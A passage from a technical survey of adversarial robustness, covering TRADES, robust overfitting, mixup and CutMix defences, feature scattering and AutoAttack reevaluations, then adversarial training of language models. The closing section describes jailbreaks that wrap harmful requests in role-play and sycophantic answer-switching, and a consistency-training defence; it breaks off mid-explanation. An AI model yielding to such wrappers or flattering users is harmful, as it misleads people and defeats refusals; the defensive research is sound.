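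The share due to the loss is smaller. The TRADES network is 9 points ahead of the Mądry-style one on RobustBench, but their training may have differed in other ways. When Liu and colleagues trained wide CIFAR-10 networks under matched conditions, TRADES beat ordinary adversarial training by 2 to 4 points. Robust accuracy has risen by 20.6 points from the original TRADES network to the current leader. Changes to the loss and other parts of training account for 5 of these points, judging by the best WRN-34-10 trained without added images. Most of the remaining 15.7 points probably come from generated data and larger networks, though the entries differ in too many ways for an exact division.

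The error decomposition shows what has changed. The boundary errors here are lower bounds, because AutoAttack may miss some perturbations.

| CIFAR-10 network | Natural error | Boundary error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method of Mądry and colleagues | 12.86% | 43.10% | 55.96% |
| TRADES | 15.08% | 31.84% | 46.92% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | 6.32% | 19.97% | 26.29% |

TRADES lowered the boundary error but raised the natural error. The later network lowered both, so the trade-off in the β table comes partly from limited data and network size and is not a fixed property of the task.

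*RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, accepts only deterministic defences that have usable gradients and run no optimisation at test time, but its leaderboard still needs adaptive attacks. MeanSparse, an operation that suppresses small variations in the activations of a finished network, appeared to raise the leading model's accuracy under AutoAttack from 73.71% to 75.28%. An attack with substitute gradients then reduced it to 73.10%, below that of the unmodified network. Another model seemed to improve from 71.07% to 72.08% with MeanSparse, but the same kind of attack reduced its accuracy to 68.94%.

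Other datasets remain harder. The best CIFAR-100 network on RobustBench has a robust accuracy of about 43% at 8/255. On ImageNet, where the usual budget is only 4/255, the AutoAttack record in 2024 was 59.56% before MeanSparse raised it to 59.64%. This gain is weak evidence of an improvement, given the reversals on CIFAR-10.

High L∞ accuracy is also a poor guide to accuracy under some ordinary changes to an image. In a demonstration by Croce and colleagues on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with heavy artificial fog, a normally trained network classified 74.4% correctly, while three adversarially trained networks classified between 22.0% and 38.8% correctly. Adversarial training does improve average accuracy across many kinds of corruption.

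## Mixing examples during adversarial training and at test time

A network trained with mixup alone has almost no accuracy under multi-step attacks, so researchers have combined mixing with adversarial training, which provides the robustness. Adding ordinary mixup to adversarial training mainly improves accuracy on unperturbed images. The best-tested combination adds about three percentage points of accuracy under strong attacks. It pastes patches of one image into another and averages the network's parameters over the course of training. Mixing other images into the input at test time adds almost no robustness against an attacker who accounts for it.

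### Mixup on clean and adversarial batches

Adversarial training lowers clean accuracy, and Lamb, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Interpolated Adversarial Training*, used mixup to recover some of it. One update works as follows:

1. The network computes the mixup loss on a batch of clean images.
2. A seven-step PGD attack makes a perturbed copy of each original, unmixed image.
3. The procedure mixes the perturbed copies with one another, and their labels in the same proportions, and computes a second loss.
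4. It averages the two losses and updates the parameters.

The baseline was adversarial training on equal numbers of clean and perturbed images, without mixing. All the attacks in the table had a budget of 8/255.

| Dataset and network | Mixup | Clean | FGSM | 7-step PGD | 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, wide | No | 87.68% | 58.13% | 49.03% | 45.13% |
| CIFAR-10, wide | Yes | 93.55% | 66.17% | 50.12% | 45.11% |
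| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | No | 85.88% | 51.44% | 42.24% | 39.00% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | Yes | 89.88% | 59.29% | 44.57% | 38.38% |
| SVHN, wide | No | 93.86% | 70.90% | 53.03% | 46.53% |
| SVHN, wide | Yes | 96.53% | 77.92% | 54.26% | 41.60% |

An ordinary wide network had 95.57% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. Adversarial training lowered this by 7.9 points without mixup and by only 2.0 points with it.

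Mixup's benefit under attack shrinks as the number of attack steps grows. On the wide CIFAR-10 network, mixup added 8 points under FGSM, 1 under seven steps and none under 20. On SVHN, the wide network with mixup was 5 points worse than the baseline after 20 steps. A version with manifold mixup instead avoided this loss and reached 47.21%.

Lamb and colleagues also ran attacks of up to 1,000 steps on the smaller CIFAR-10 network, at a budget of 5/255. Between 5 and 1,000 steps, accuracy fell from 57.65% to 56.17% without mixup and from 58.71% to 54.44% with it, so the mixup network went from slightly ahead to slightly behind. Short attacks therefore overstate robustness slightly more with mixup than without it. Most of the mixup network's decline came in the first 20 steps, and transferred attacks were much weaker than white-box ones, so there is no sign of severe gradient masking.

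Two explanations for the better clean accuracy are plausible. Mixup creates new training images, and adversarial training seems to need more data than ordinary training. Mixup may also limit how much incidental detail the network stores. To test this second idea, Lamb and colleagues froze each trained network's features and trained a small classifier on them to predict 10,000 random labels. The classifier matched 92.08% of the labels after ordinary training, 97.00% after adversarial training and 71.00% after adversarial training with manifold mixup.

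Their theory extends the bound that Zhang and colleagues derived for mixup, and suggests that mixing adversarial images also protects against a further small perturbation on top of the training one. The experiments show no such benefit. At a budget of 10/255, beyond the 8/255 used in training, the smaller network kept 21.51% accuracy with mixup and 25.34% without. Mixup helped only at small budgets, where clean accuracy matters most. At 1/255, for example, accuracy was 82.10% with mixup and 78.56% without.

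### Robust overfitting

Comparisons between versions of adversarial training depend heavily on when training stops. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues and tracked accuracy under ten-step PGD. Accuracy on test images peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, then fell to 48.6% by the end of training, while accuracy on training images kept rising. This pattern is called robust overfitting, and ordinary training rarely shows anything similar.

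The same thing happened on other datasets. Accuracy under attack fell from 61.0% to 54.4% on SVHN and from 28.1% to 21.4% on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, at a budget of 4/255, it fell from 37.3% to 14.5%. Larger networks did better overall but still overfitted.

The simplest remedy is early stopping, which means keeping the checkpoint with the highest accuracy under attack on held-out images. For a small ResNet, using 1,000 held-out images to choose the checkpoint gave 53.1% accuracy under attack, compared with 53.3% for the checkpoint that did best on the test set.

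The choice of checkpoint probably accounts for much of the published gap of nearly ten points between TRADES and plain adversarial training. When Rice and colleagues reran the TRADES code, accuracy was 55.9% at the best checkpoint and 49.4% at the end. Plain adversarial training with early stopping reached 57.7% under the 20-step attack, slightly above the published TRADES figure. The smaller lead that Liu and colleagues measured under matched conditions better indicates what the TRADES loss contributes.

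Mixup reduces robust overfitting but does not replace early stopping. With mixup, the small ResNet's robust accuracy was 53.7% at its best checkpoint and 50.9% at the end of training. The gain at the best checkpoint was too small to distinguish from chance. Cutout, which blanks out a square of each image, gave 53.3% at the best checkpoint and 51.2% at the end. The only method that clearly raised the best accuracy was adding 500,000 images with guessed labels, which brought it to 59.8%.

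Lamb and colleagues trained for 200 epochs with the same two learning-rate cuts. If they kept the final networks, both the baseline and the mixup version had probably lost some robustness by then.

### CutMix and averaged weights

Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness*, found a way to make mixing useful despite these results. They combined it with weight averaging, which keeps a second set of parameters θ′ alongside the trained parameters θ and updates it after every step:

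$$\theta' \leftarrow \tau\theta' + (1-\tau)\theta$$

Testing uses θ′. With the paper's setting of τ = 0.999, the average covers roughly the last 1,000 updates, or about ten passes through the CIFAR-10 training set.

Adversarially trained networks tend to be close to linear in small regions, so averaging the parameters of similar networks has nearly the same effect as averaging their predictions. Such an ensemble works best when its members are equally accurate but make different mistakes. Robust overfitting undermines the ensemble by making the later networks in the average worse than the earlier ones.

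Mixing keeps networks from later in training useful for averaging. In one CutMix run, three snapshots had about the same accuracy under attack, yet each made an average of 888 errors per 10,000 test images that neither of the other two made. With CutMix, averaging over a longer period always helped. With ordinary random cropping, the best setting was τ = 0.9925, which covers only about 130 updates, because longer averages included too many overfitted networks.

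The table shows accuracy under attack for a WRN-28-10 trained with the TRADES loss on CIFAR-10. The mixup figure and the lower CutMix figure are derived from differences that Rebuffi and colleagues reported.

| Augmentation | Without averaging | With averaging |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.27% | 49.74% |
| Random cropping | 53.66% | 54.44% |
| Mixup | – | 55.35% |
| CutMix | 52.53% | 57.50% |

Without averaging, CutMix was slightly worse than random cropping, which is why earlier researchers had concluded that this kind of augmentation did not help. Averaging added 5 points to CutMix and less than 1 to cropping. Cropping, which is so routine that papers rarely discuss it, made the largest difference in the table, adding more than 11 points over no augmentation.

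CutMix improved robustness about three times as much as mixup. Mixup worked best at α = 0.2, where most blends look almost like one of the originals, and accuracy fell as α rose. CutMix and Cutout worked best with patches 20 pixels wide, which cover 39% of a CIFAR-10 image. Rebuffi and colleagues suggest that blending destroys fine local detail, while pasting preserves it inside each patch. Inverting the colours and reducing the number of brightness levels, which also alter pixel values everywhere, harmed robustness.

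This ranking is the reverse of what Kim and colleagues found with FGSM on a wide CIFAR-100 network. The new comparison is far more reliable, though, because its attack combined two versions of APGD, with five restarts each, and MultiTargeted, with ten restarts.

CutMix helped at every network size, with averaging used throughout:

| Network | Clean, cropping | Clean, CutMix | Under attack, cropping | Under attack, CutMix |
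|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 83.12% | 80.57% | 50.52% | 52.28% |
| WRN-28-10 | 84.32% | 86.09% | 54.44% | 57.50% |
| WRN-34-20 | 85.80% | 87.80% | 55.69% | 59.25% |
| WRN-70-16 | 86.02% | 87.25% | 57.17% | 60.07% |

The small network's robust accuracy rose least and its clean accuracy fell, probably because it had too little capacity to fit the harder images. The wide networks improved on both measures. At the time, 60.07% was the highest robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a network trained without extra data.

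The mixed attack lacked AutoAttack's gradient-free component, but this seems to have made little difference. On CIFAR-100, the largest CutMix network had an accuracy of 32.43% under the full AutoAttack and 33.24% under the mixed attack. The previous best without extra data was 30.03% under AutoAttack. CutMix also added 2.0 points on Tiny ImageNet but only 0.5 on SVHN, where many photographs contain several digits and a pasted patch can easily make the label ambiguous.

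CutMix should help less when extra data already prevents robust overfitting, since CutMix works by preventing it too. Rebuffi and colleagues found that robust overfitting disappeared when they trained on 500,000 extra images with guessed labels, while weight averaging still raised accuracy. Extra data also has a larger effect than mixing. Among the WRN-70-16 networks on RobustBench, one million generated images were associated with a gain of about 7 points, compared with 3 points for CutMix.

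### Mixing along the attack direction

Ordinary mixup constrains a network along lines between photographs, but an attacker moves in other directions. Lee, Lee and Yoon (2020), in *Adversarial Vertex Mixup*, placed the lines where the attack goes. Their method mixes an image with an exaggerated version of its own perturbation, so it needs no second photograph. If δ is the perturbation that PGD finds for image x, the far end of the line, or adversarial vertex, is x + γδ. Each training image is a random point on that line:

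$$\hat{x} = a\,x + (1-a)(x+\gamma\delta), \qquad \hat{y} = a\,\phi(y,\lambda_1) + (1-a)\,\phi(y,\lambda_2)$$

Here a is uniform between 0 and 1, and φ(y, λ) is a softened label that gives the correct class a probability of λ and splits the rest equally among the other classes. On CIFAR-10, Lee and colleagues set γ = 2, λ₁ = 1 and λ₂ = 0.1. The label then gives the correct class a probability of 1 at the clean image and is uniform over the ten classes at the vertex, which can lie up to 16/255 away. At x + δ, the edge of the normal budget, the correct class has a probability of 0.55 and each other class 0.05.

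Lee and colleagues justify the soft labels with a model in which one feature predicts the class strongly and many others predict it weakly. In a small sample, some of the weak features look strong by chance. Adversarial training then relies on those and drives the weights of the other weak features to zero, although the best weights for new data are above zero. Lee and colleagues argue that softer labels stop training from driving these weights to zero. The model is linear and its data are Gaussian, so it illustrates a possible cause of robust overfitting but does not show that image networks overfit for this reason.

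The gains looked large on CIFAR-10 with a WRN-34-10. The last column shows results for PGD with a different loss, based on the gap between the correct logit and the largest wrong one.

| Training | Clean | FGSM | 10-step PGD | 20-step PGD | 20-step PGD, logit gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 86.88% | 62.68% | 47.69% | 46.34% | 47.35% |
| Adversarial, label smoothing | 87.28% | 66.09% | 53.49% | 50.87% | 50.60% |
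| Adversarial vertex mixup | 93.24% | 78.25% | 62.67% | 58.23% | 53.63% |

The method gained 11.9 points over adversarial training under 20-step PGD but only 6.3 when the attack used the logit gap. It also lost 4.4 points when the attack went from 10 to 20 steps, compared with 1.4 for the baseline, so the attack had probably not converged. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the method may not withstand types of attack not used in training, and that the problem is worse on datasets with more classes, such as CIFAR-100.

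The baseline also makes the gain look larger. Its accuracy under PGD began to fall halfway through training, a clear case of robust overfitting. In tests by Rice and colleagues, a similar wide network reached 57.7% with early stopping alone, almost the same as the 58.23% here, although the attack settings differed. Label smoothing also accounts for part of the gain, and Ma and colleagues later showed that a stronger attack can erase smoothing's apparent benefit in adversarial training.

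Lee and colleagues also report that vertex mixup beats TRADES under 20-step PGD, with 58.27% accuracy against 56.61%. But TRADES kept 53.08% under the full AutoAttack, while a 20-step attack on the logit gap was enough to reduce vertex mixup to 53.63%. Vertex mixup's improvement in clean accuracy is much more convincing than its lead in robustness.

The paper then combines the method with Feature Scatter, which builds its training perturbations from the relations between images in a batch. The combination kept 81.88% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 100-step PGD and 69.50% when the attack used the logit gap. The first figure is hard to believe because it is 8 points above the current RobustBench leader's accuracy under AutoAttack.

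The labels may explain what went wrong. In this version, they gave the correct class a probability of 0.5 at the clean image and 0.7 at the perturbed one, so training rewarded the network for becoming more confident in the correct class as the input moved in the attack's direction. An attack that follows the cross-entropy gradient could easily move in the wrong direction on such a network. On CIFAR-100, with labels of the same kind, FGSM raised accuracy from 78.62% to 78.92%. On CIFAR-10, changing the correct class's probability at the perturbed image from 0.7 to 0.3 lowered accuracy under 20-step PGD from 82.31% to 57.67% but barely changed clean accuracy.

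### Mixing at test time

Pang, Xu and Zhu (2019), in *Mixup Inference*, left training alone and changed how a mixup-trained network classifies an image. The procedure blends the input x with a randomly chosen clean image s, classifies the blend, repeats this with other images and averages the predictions. If x is a clean image x₀ plus an attacker's perturbation δ, each blend is

$$\lambda x + (1-\lambda)s = \big[\lambda x_0 + (1-\lambda)s\big] + \lambda\delta$$

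Mixing with λ = 0.6 shrinks a perturbation of 8/255 to 4.8/255. The mixed image also differs from the one the perturbation was built for, which may make the perturbation less effective.

In the stronger version, s comes from any class except the one the network predicts for x. An ideal mixup network would then give a clean image's class an average probability of 0.6 and each of the other nine classes about 0.04. If an attack has changed the prediction, none of the images blended with x come from the wrongly predicted class, so averaging tends to lower that class's probability.

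Shrinking the perturbation helps less than it seems to, because the original image shrinks by the same factor. For a linear model, the average logits would be

$$\lambda z(x) + (1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}[z(s)]$$

If the average logits of the added images are the same for every class, the same class keeps the largest logit for every input, so the same attacks succeed. Any gain must come from the choice of s or from the network's nonlinearity. A perturbation built for one image may fail on the blends, but an attacker who knows about the blending can search for one that works on them.

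Pang and colleagues first tested attackers who did not know about the defence. They used a CIFAR-10 network trained with interpolated adversarial training, averaged 30 predictions per image and attacked with 200-step PGD at 8/255. The defence raised accuracy under attack from 42.5% to 63.3% but lowered clean accuracy from 89.7% to 84.2%. Random cropping and resizing, which uses no other images, did nearly as well at 60.3%. For a network trained with mixup alone, the defence raised accuracy under attack from 3.1% to 18.3%.

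They also tried an attacker who knew about the mixing, and accuracy was still about 57%. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, found a flaw in that test when they read the code. The test ran separate attacks against different blends and averaged the resulting perturbations. If each attack is ineffective, the averaged perturbation is unlikely to be much better. Averaging the gradients at every step, as Athalye and colleagues had done with other randomised defences, lets a single perturbation improve against many blends at once.

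Tramèr and colleagues included the whole mixing procedure in the attack and drew new images at each step. With 50 steps of PGD, accuracy fell to 43.9%, compared with 42.5% for the same network without the defence. They did not use restarts or longer runs because the mixing made each step computationally intensive, but they expected either to lower the figure. The defence therefore lowers clean accuracy by 5.5 points and requires many extra predictions per image, while raising accuracy under attack by at most 1.4 points.

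## Perturbations built from other training examples

Mixup changes a training image by blending in a second one. In two other defences, other images only help to choose the direction of a small perturbation, which stays within the usual size limit. Feature scattering chooses perturbations for a whole batch together, while adversarial interpolation training moves each image's features towards those of another image. In the original papers, the reported accuracies under attack on CIFAR-10 were far above that of ordinary adversarial training. AutoAttack later reduced both to about 36%, which is below ordinary adversarial training.

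### The case against using labels

Adversarial training usually finds its perturbations by raising the loss on the correct label. In *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks Using Feature Scattering-based Adversarial Training*, Zhang and Wang (2019) object to this for two reasons.

One problem is label leaking. The perturbation can depend so closely on the correct label that the network learns to identify the class from the perturbation instead of the image. During training, accuracy on perturbed images then rises above accuracy on clean ones. Using more attack steps helps but slows training, and aiming the attack at a wrong class does not completely remove the problem.

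The other objection is that label-based attacks push every image towards the current decision boundary, regardless of where the other images lie. Zhang and Wang argue that natural images occupy a thin region of the space of possible pixel values, and that these perturbations distort that region. They wanted perturbations that account for how the images are arranged and point in more varied directions.

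### Optimal transport between batches

Their solution is to perturb a batch so that its features, taken together, move as far as possible from those of the clean batch. They measure this with optimal transport, which is the lowest total cost of turning one collection into another. For n clean images and n perturbed ones, each with a weight of 1/n, the distance is

$$\mathcal{D} = \min_{T}\; \sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} T_{ij}\, c(x_i, x'_j)$$

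T_ij is the weight that moves from clean image i to perturbed image j, and every row and column of T must sum to 1/n. The cost c is one minus the cosine similarity of the two images' logit vectors.

Suppose the batch contains a cat and a truck, with these costs:

| | Perturbed cat | Perturbed truck |
|---|---|---|
| Clean cat | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Clean truck | 0.8 | 0.3 |

Matching each image with its own copy gives an average of (0.1 + 0.3)/2 = 0.2, and matching each with the other's copy gives 0.7. The distance is the smaller value, 0.2. If a stronger perturbation gave the cat exactly the truck's original logits and the truck the cat's, the network would misclassify both images, but the distance would be zero because each image's original logits would be identical to those of the other's copy. The search therefore favours perturbations that move the logits to values that no clean image in the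 batch has.

One training update works as follows:

1. The procedure moves each image to a random point within the budget.
2. It computes the logits of the clean and perturbed images and approximates the cheapest matching with the Sinkhorn algorithm, a fast method for such problems.
3. It takes one step of size ε in the direction of the sign of the distance's gradient, then clips each image to the budget.
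4. It updates the network on the perturbed images, using heavily smoothed labels that give the correct class a probability of about one half.

The search maximises the transport distance, while the update minimises the cross-entropy, so this is no longer the min-max problem of Mądry and colleagues. Label information can still leak into the search even though the search doesn't use the label, because the distance depends on the logits, and for most training images the largest logit already identifies the correct class.

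### The claimed robustness

Zhang and Wang trained WRN-28-10 networks and attacked them at 8/255. The table includes versions of their method with a different perturbation or matching. The last column shows results for PGD on the gap between the correct logit and the largest wrong one.

| Training | Clean | 20-step PGD | 100-step PGD | 100-step PGD, logit gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
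| Method of Mądry and colleagues | 85.7% | 44.9% | 44.8% | 45.4% |
| Feature scattering | 90.0% | 70.5% | 68.6% | 60.6% |
| Random perturbation instead | 95.3% | 29.9% | 18.3% | 26.2% |
| Label-based perturbation instead | 86.9% | 56.0% | 54.5% | 50.3% |
| Each image matched only with its own copy | 87.4% | 57.5% | 56.0% | 50.6% |
| Each image matched equally with all copies | 90.0% | 57.1% | 54.7% | 51.4% |

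Accuracy under 20-step PGD was about 13 points lower when either simpler matching replaced optimal transport. This suggests that optimal transport matters a great deal for robustness, but the same gap could appear if it only made the gradients harder for the attack to follow. The label-based version also beat the method of Mądry and colleagues by almost ten points under 100-step PGD, although it took only one attack step in training instead of seven. Its smoothed labels and longer training schedule may explain much of that lead.

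Some of the original results already pointed to a problem with feature scattering. Attacking the logit gap instead of the cross-entropy lowered its accuracy by 8 points but slightly raised that of the ordinary adversarially trained network. On CIFAR-100, the same change of attack lowered feature scattering's accuracy by almost 16 points, from 46.2% to 30.6%. On SVHN, increasing PGD from 20 to 100 steps lowered its accuracy from 62.9% to 52.0%, while the method of Mądry and colleagues dropped only from 47.9% to 46.0%.

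Zhang and Wang also tested their model on adversarial examples transferred from other networks, and it kept at least 79.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Their project page, *Feature Scattering Adversarial Training*, cites these results as evidence that the robustness did not come from gradient masking. Weak transferred attacks cannot establish that, because they only show that examples built on those networks fail. The NeurIPS 2019 review summary recommended accepting the paper but asked for more gradient-free attacks and for corrections to the tests with restarts and black-box attacks. The reviewers also agreed that the paper's only theorem was meaningless and should be removed.

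### Adversarial interpolation training

Zhang and Xu (2020) presented adversarial interpolation training as a simple way to improve robustness. The method perturbs each image so that its features move towards those of another training image, and it also changes the label. Unlike mixup, it does not blend the second image's pixels into the first.

The perturbation moves an image's features towards those of a second image. A cat might move towards a particular truck in one batch and a ship in another, so training covers a range of possible confusions. The search for the perturbation uses only the two images' features, so it does not follow the gradient of the loss on the correct label.

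The paper's reported accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 was 68.7%. When Ma and colleagues attacked the released network with 100-step PGD and five restarts, accuracy was higher, at 73.05%. That is close to the current RobustBench leader's accuracy under AutoAttack.

### What AutoAttack found

Croce and Hein tested the released networks for both methods and for ordinary adversarial training, all with perturbations of up to 8/255. The table gives the results of the four attacks in AutoAttack and of an untargeted version of the attack on the logit ratio (DLR).

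| Test | Method of Mądry and colleagues | Feature scattering | Adversarial interpolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 87.14% | 89.98% | 90.25% |
| Reported accuracy under attack | 47.04% | 60.6% | 68.7% |
| APGD, cross-entropy | 44.75% | 64.42% | 71.40% |
| APGD, untargeted DLR | 46.03% | 48.96% | 49.40% |
| APGD, targeted DLR | 44.28% | 37.29% | 37.54% |
| Targeted FAB | 44.75% | 38.48% | 38.99% |
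| Square Attack | 53.10% | 59.12% | 66.88% |
| AutoAttack | 44.04% | 36.64% | 36.45% |
| Drop from the reported figure | 3.0 points | 24.0 points | 32.3 points |

In the reported figures, feature scattering was 14 points ahead of ordinary adversarial training and adversarial interpolation was 22 points ahead. Under AutoAttack, both were more than 7 points behind it. Croce and Hein measured the drop for feature scattering from its result under the logit-gap attack. The drop would be larger if measured from its higher result under 100-step PGD.

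Square Attack succeeded more often than the cross-entropy attack on both defences, even though it uses no gradients. On the ordinary adversarially trained network, it was 8 points weaker than the cross-entropy attack, as expected when gradients are informative.

Most of the remaining difference comes from the choice of loss and target. For feature scattering, replacing the cross-entropy with the logit ratio lowered accuracy by 15 points, and targeting nine wrong classes in turn lowered it by another 12. Neither change affected the accuracy of ordinary adversarial training by more than 2 points.

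### Why PGD missed so many adversarial examples

Ma and colleagues traced much of the problem to imbalanced gradients, in which lowering the correct logit takes priority over raising a wrong one. They measured the imbalance on the pixels where these two aims require opposite changes, as the ratio between the total gradient where one aim dominates and the total where the other does. Both defences had much higher ratios than ordinary adversarial training.

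A further experiment ran 20-step PGD on only one part of the logit gap at a time. On both defences, raising the largest wrong logit while ignoring the correct one fooled the network more often than attacking the whole gap. On the ordinary adversarially trained network, this partial attack was less effective.

A plot of the loss for one image on the adversarial interpolation network shows how this can happen. The gap between the logits barely changed in the direction that lowered the correct logit, but closed quickly in the opposite direction. The attack could succeed in that opposite direction because a wrong logit rose faster than the correct one. A flat loss in the direction that PGD follows is therefore poor evidence that the surrounding region is safe.

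The next table shows how accuracy fell as the search improved. Output-diversified initialisation starts the attack from points where the network's logits vary widely. Ma and colleagues designed the margin decomposition attack for imbalanced gradients.

| Attack | Ordinary adversarial training | Feature scattering | Adversarial interpolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, cross-entropy | 45.32% | 69.35% | 73.05% |
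| PGD, logit gap | 51.49% | 69.56% | 73.12% |
| Output-diversified initialisation | 47.23% | 44.89% | 50.85% |
| Margin decomposition | 44.70% | 42.16% | 45.07% |
| Margin decomposition, each wrong class in turn | 44.49% | 36.72% | 37.54% |

Attacking the logit gap did not help by itself in these tests, unlike in Zhang and Wang's evaluation of feature scattering, where they measured 60.6%. Using more varied starting positions lowered the apparent accuracy of both defences by over 20 percentage points. Margin decomposition lowered it further, but another 5 to 8 points disappeared only when the attack tried every wrong class as a target. Imbalanced gradients therefore explain part of the failure, and the choice of target class explains another part.

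Both defences soften their labels, and Ma and colleagues suspect that this unbalances the gradients, as it did in their tests of label smoothing. *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness* (2020) also concludes that label smoothing gives incomplete robustness, which attacks can break by using larger steps, restarts and different starting points.

Results for a related defence suggest that using other images does not explain the overstated robustness. *Bilateral Adversarial Training* (2019), by the same two researchers as feature scattering, perturbs each image towards its most confusing wrong class and also perturbs the label, without using a second training image. It also uses a one-step attack, and its developers believed that a random start and this choice of target prevented label leaking and gradient masking. Croce and Hein tested two of its networks with AutoAttack, which reduced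 their accuracies under attack from the reported 58.6% and 66.9% to 29.35% and 26.93%.

Softened labels are probably not the whole explanation either. In multi-step adversarial training, label smoothing inflated accuracy under PGD by only about 6 points, much less than the gaps seen here. The one-step search during training probably contributes too. *Guidance Through Surrogate* (2022) deliberately produced masked gradients with Mask-AT, which combines FGSM perturbations, a larger random start and label smoothing. Feature scattering combines much the same elements, but also uses a transport distance. Separating the effects of softened labels and one-step search would require using AutoAttack to test networks trained with hard labels and others trained with several attack steps.

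### The robustness that remained

Although the claims were inflated, the defences did provide some robustness. Ten steps of PGD at this budget reduce an ordinary network's accuracy to zero, while feature scattering and adversarial interpolation both kept more than 36% under AutoAttack. Ma and colleagues replaced two of AutoAttack's four components with their own attacks, which lowered the accuracy of feature scattering only from 36.65% to 36.25%. For adversarial interpolation, the new ensemble left 36.55%, slightly more than AutoAttack's 36.46%. These figures are still upper bounds on robust accuracy, but the close agreement between two strong ensembles makes a further large drop less likely.

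The networks also had about 3 points more clean accuracy than the one trained with the method of Mądry and colleagues, so they may simply be at a different point on the trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness. Feature scattering falls between the ResNet-18 networks trained with TRADES at β = 0.1 and β = 0.4 on both measures, although it used a larger network and its test was stronger.

Feature scattering is also relatively fast to train. With one attack step per update for 200 epochs, it needs about half as many gradient computations through the network as training with seven steps per update for 100 epochs, not counting the transport calculation. A method with this speed and accuracy could be a useful compromise, but not the large advance in robustness that the PGD results suggested.

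### Later uses of a second image

Later methods still use a second example but change its role. *Robust Regularization with Adversarial Labelling of Perturbed Samples* moves each image towards another and finds the worst-case label instead of the worst-case image. An exact formula gives this label, so the method needs no attack steps. The paper describes the method as an effective form of adversarial training, but its perturbations, like mixup's, only follow lines between images.

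In *Adversarially Optimized Mixup for Robust Classification*, Bunk and colleagues (2021) run PGD through the mixing operation to find blends of images on which the network's predictions change abruptly. They also try adjusting the mixing ratio in the same way. This addresses a weakness of ordinary mixup, which picks blends at random and so may rarely find those on which the network behaves worst.

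In *Guided Interpolation for Adversarial Training*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021) observe that attacks succeed on fewer training images as adversarial training proceeds, and that the images they fail on contribute less to robustness. Their method uses information from the previous epoch to guide the mixing, so that attacks succeed on a larger share of the mixed images.

Chen and colleagues also dispute the original argument for mixup. They argue that a steady change in predictions from one class to another helps clean accuracy but harms robustness, because a robust network should give the same answer throughout each class's cluster of images. They report gains on several datasets and with several kinds of adversarial training. Rebuffi and colleagues found a smaller benefit from mixup than from CutMix, which is consistent with Chen and colleagues' argument, although CutMix differs from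 mixup in other ways too.

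## Pairing and smoothness penalties in language models

Text is a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) from a fixed list, so even the smallest edit adds, removes or replaces a whole token, whereas an attacker can change an image by making one pixel slightly brighter. Researchers have adapted the pairing losses to text in two ways. Early methods perturb the embeddings, which are the vectors of numbers that a language model looks up for each token. Later methods pair a prompt with a rewritten version and train the model to treat the two alike.

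### Perturbing the embeddings

Jiang, He and colleagues (2019), in *SMART*, added a virtual adversarial penalty to fine-tuning, the stage that adapts a pre-trained model to a particular task. If x now stands for the embeddings of a text, the penalty is

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x+\delta)\big) + \mathrm{KL}\big(p(x+\delta)\,\|\,p(x)\big)\Big]$$

The penalty is symmetric because it adds the KL divergence in both directions. The search for a perturbation starts from small random noise and takes a single gradient step. The step size is 0.001 and the budget is only 0.00001, so clipping leaves many entries at the edge of the budget, much as FGSM does. Swapping a word changes an embedding far more than this, so the penalty never covers an edit that an attacker could make.

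SMART also penalises predictions that move too far from those of recent versions of the model. On RTE, a small dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, the full method raised the accuracy of the language model BERT from 63.5% to 71.2%. Accuracy was 71.2% with only the smoothness penalty and 70.8% with only the other penalty, so the gain didn't depend on smoothing the response to perturbations.

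In *Adversarial Training for Large Neural Language Models*, Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2020) applied a similar penalty during pre-training, also with one gradient step, and called the method ALUM. Both groups tested robustness on ANLI, a set of questions that people wrote to fool earlier language models. SMART raised the test accuracy of RoBERTa, a larger relative of BERT, from 49.7% to 57.1%, and ALUM raised it to 57.0%.

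ALUM's results for BERT include a fairer baseline, which trained without the penalty for about the same length of time:

| Benchmark | BERT | BERT, longer training | ALUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANLI, accuracy | 47.4% | 47.8% | 50.1% |
| HellaSwag, accuracy | 39.5% | 40.3% | 44.0% |
| SQuAD with a misleading sentence added, F1 score | 54.0 | 56.2 | 60.4 |
| Ordinary SQuAD, F1 score | 88.5 | 89.6 | 90.8 |

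(HellaSwag asks for the most plausible ending to a passage. SQuAD asks questions about a passage, and its F1 score measures the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one.)

ALUM scored 4.2 points higher than longer training on the misleading version of SQuAD and 1.2 points higher on the ordinary version. But in both cases it closed about a tenth of the gap to a perfect score, so the gains may come from a better model in general, with no particular resistance to attack.

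These benchmarks are fixed lists of questions that nobody optimised against the trained models, so they are closer to transferred attacks than to white-box ones. Liu and colleagues cite an attack that replaces a few words and lowers BERT's accuracy on Yelp reviews from 95.6% to 6.8%, but their own robustness tests used only fixed benchmarks.

### Pairing clean and wrapped prompts

A chat model may refuse a harmful request when a user asks directly but comply when the same request appears inside a role-play, which is one kind of jailbreak. It may also answer a question correctly but switch to a wrong answer when the user suggests one, which researchers call sycophancy. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) treats both as failures of consistency. The model already behaves well on the clean prompt x, so it is trained to behave the same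 way on the wrapped prompt x′, which adds the role-play or the user's suggested answer.

They compare two losses. Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), which Chua and colleagues had introduced against biased reasoning, works on outputs. The initial model writes a response y to the clean prompt, and training makes that response more likely after the wrapped prompt:

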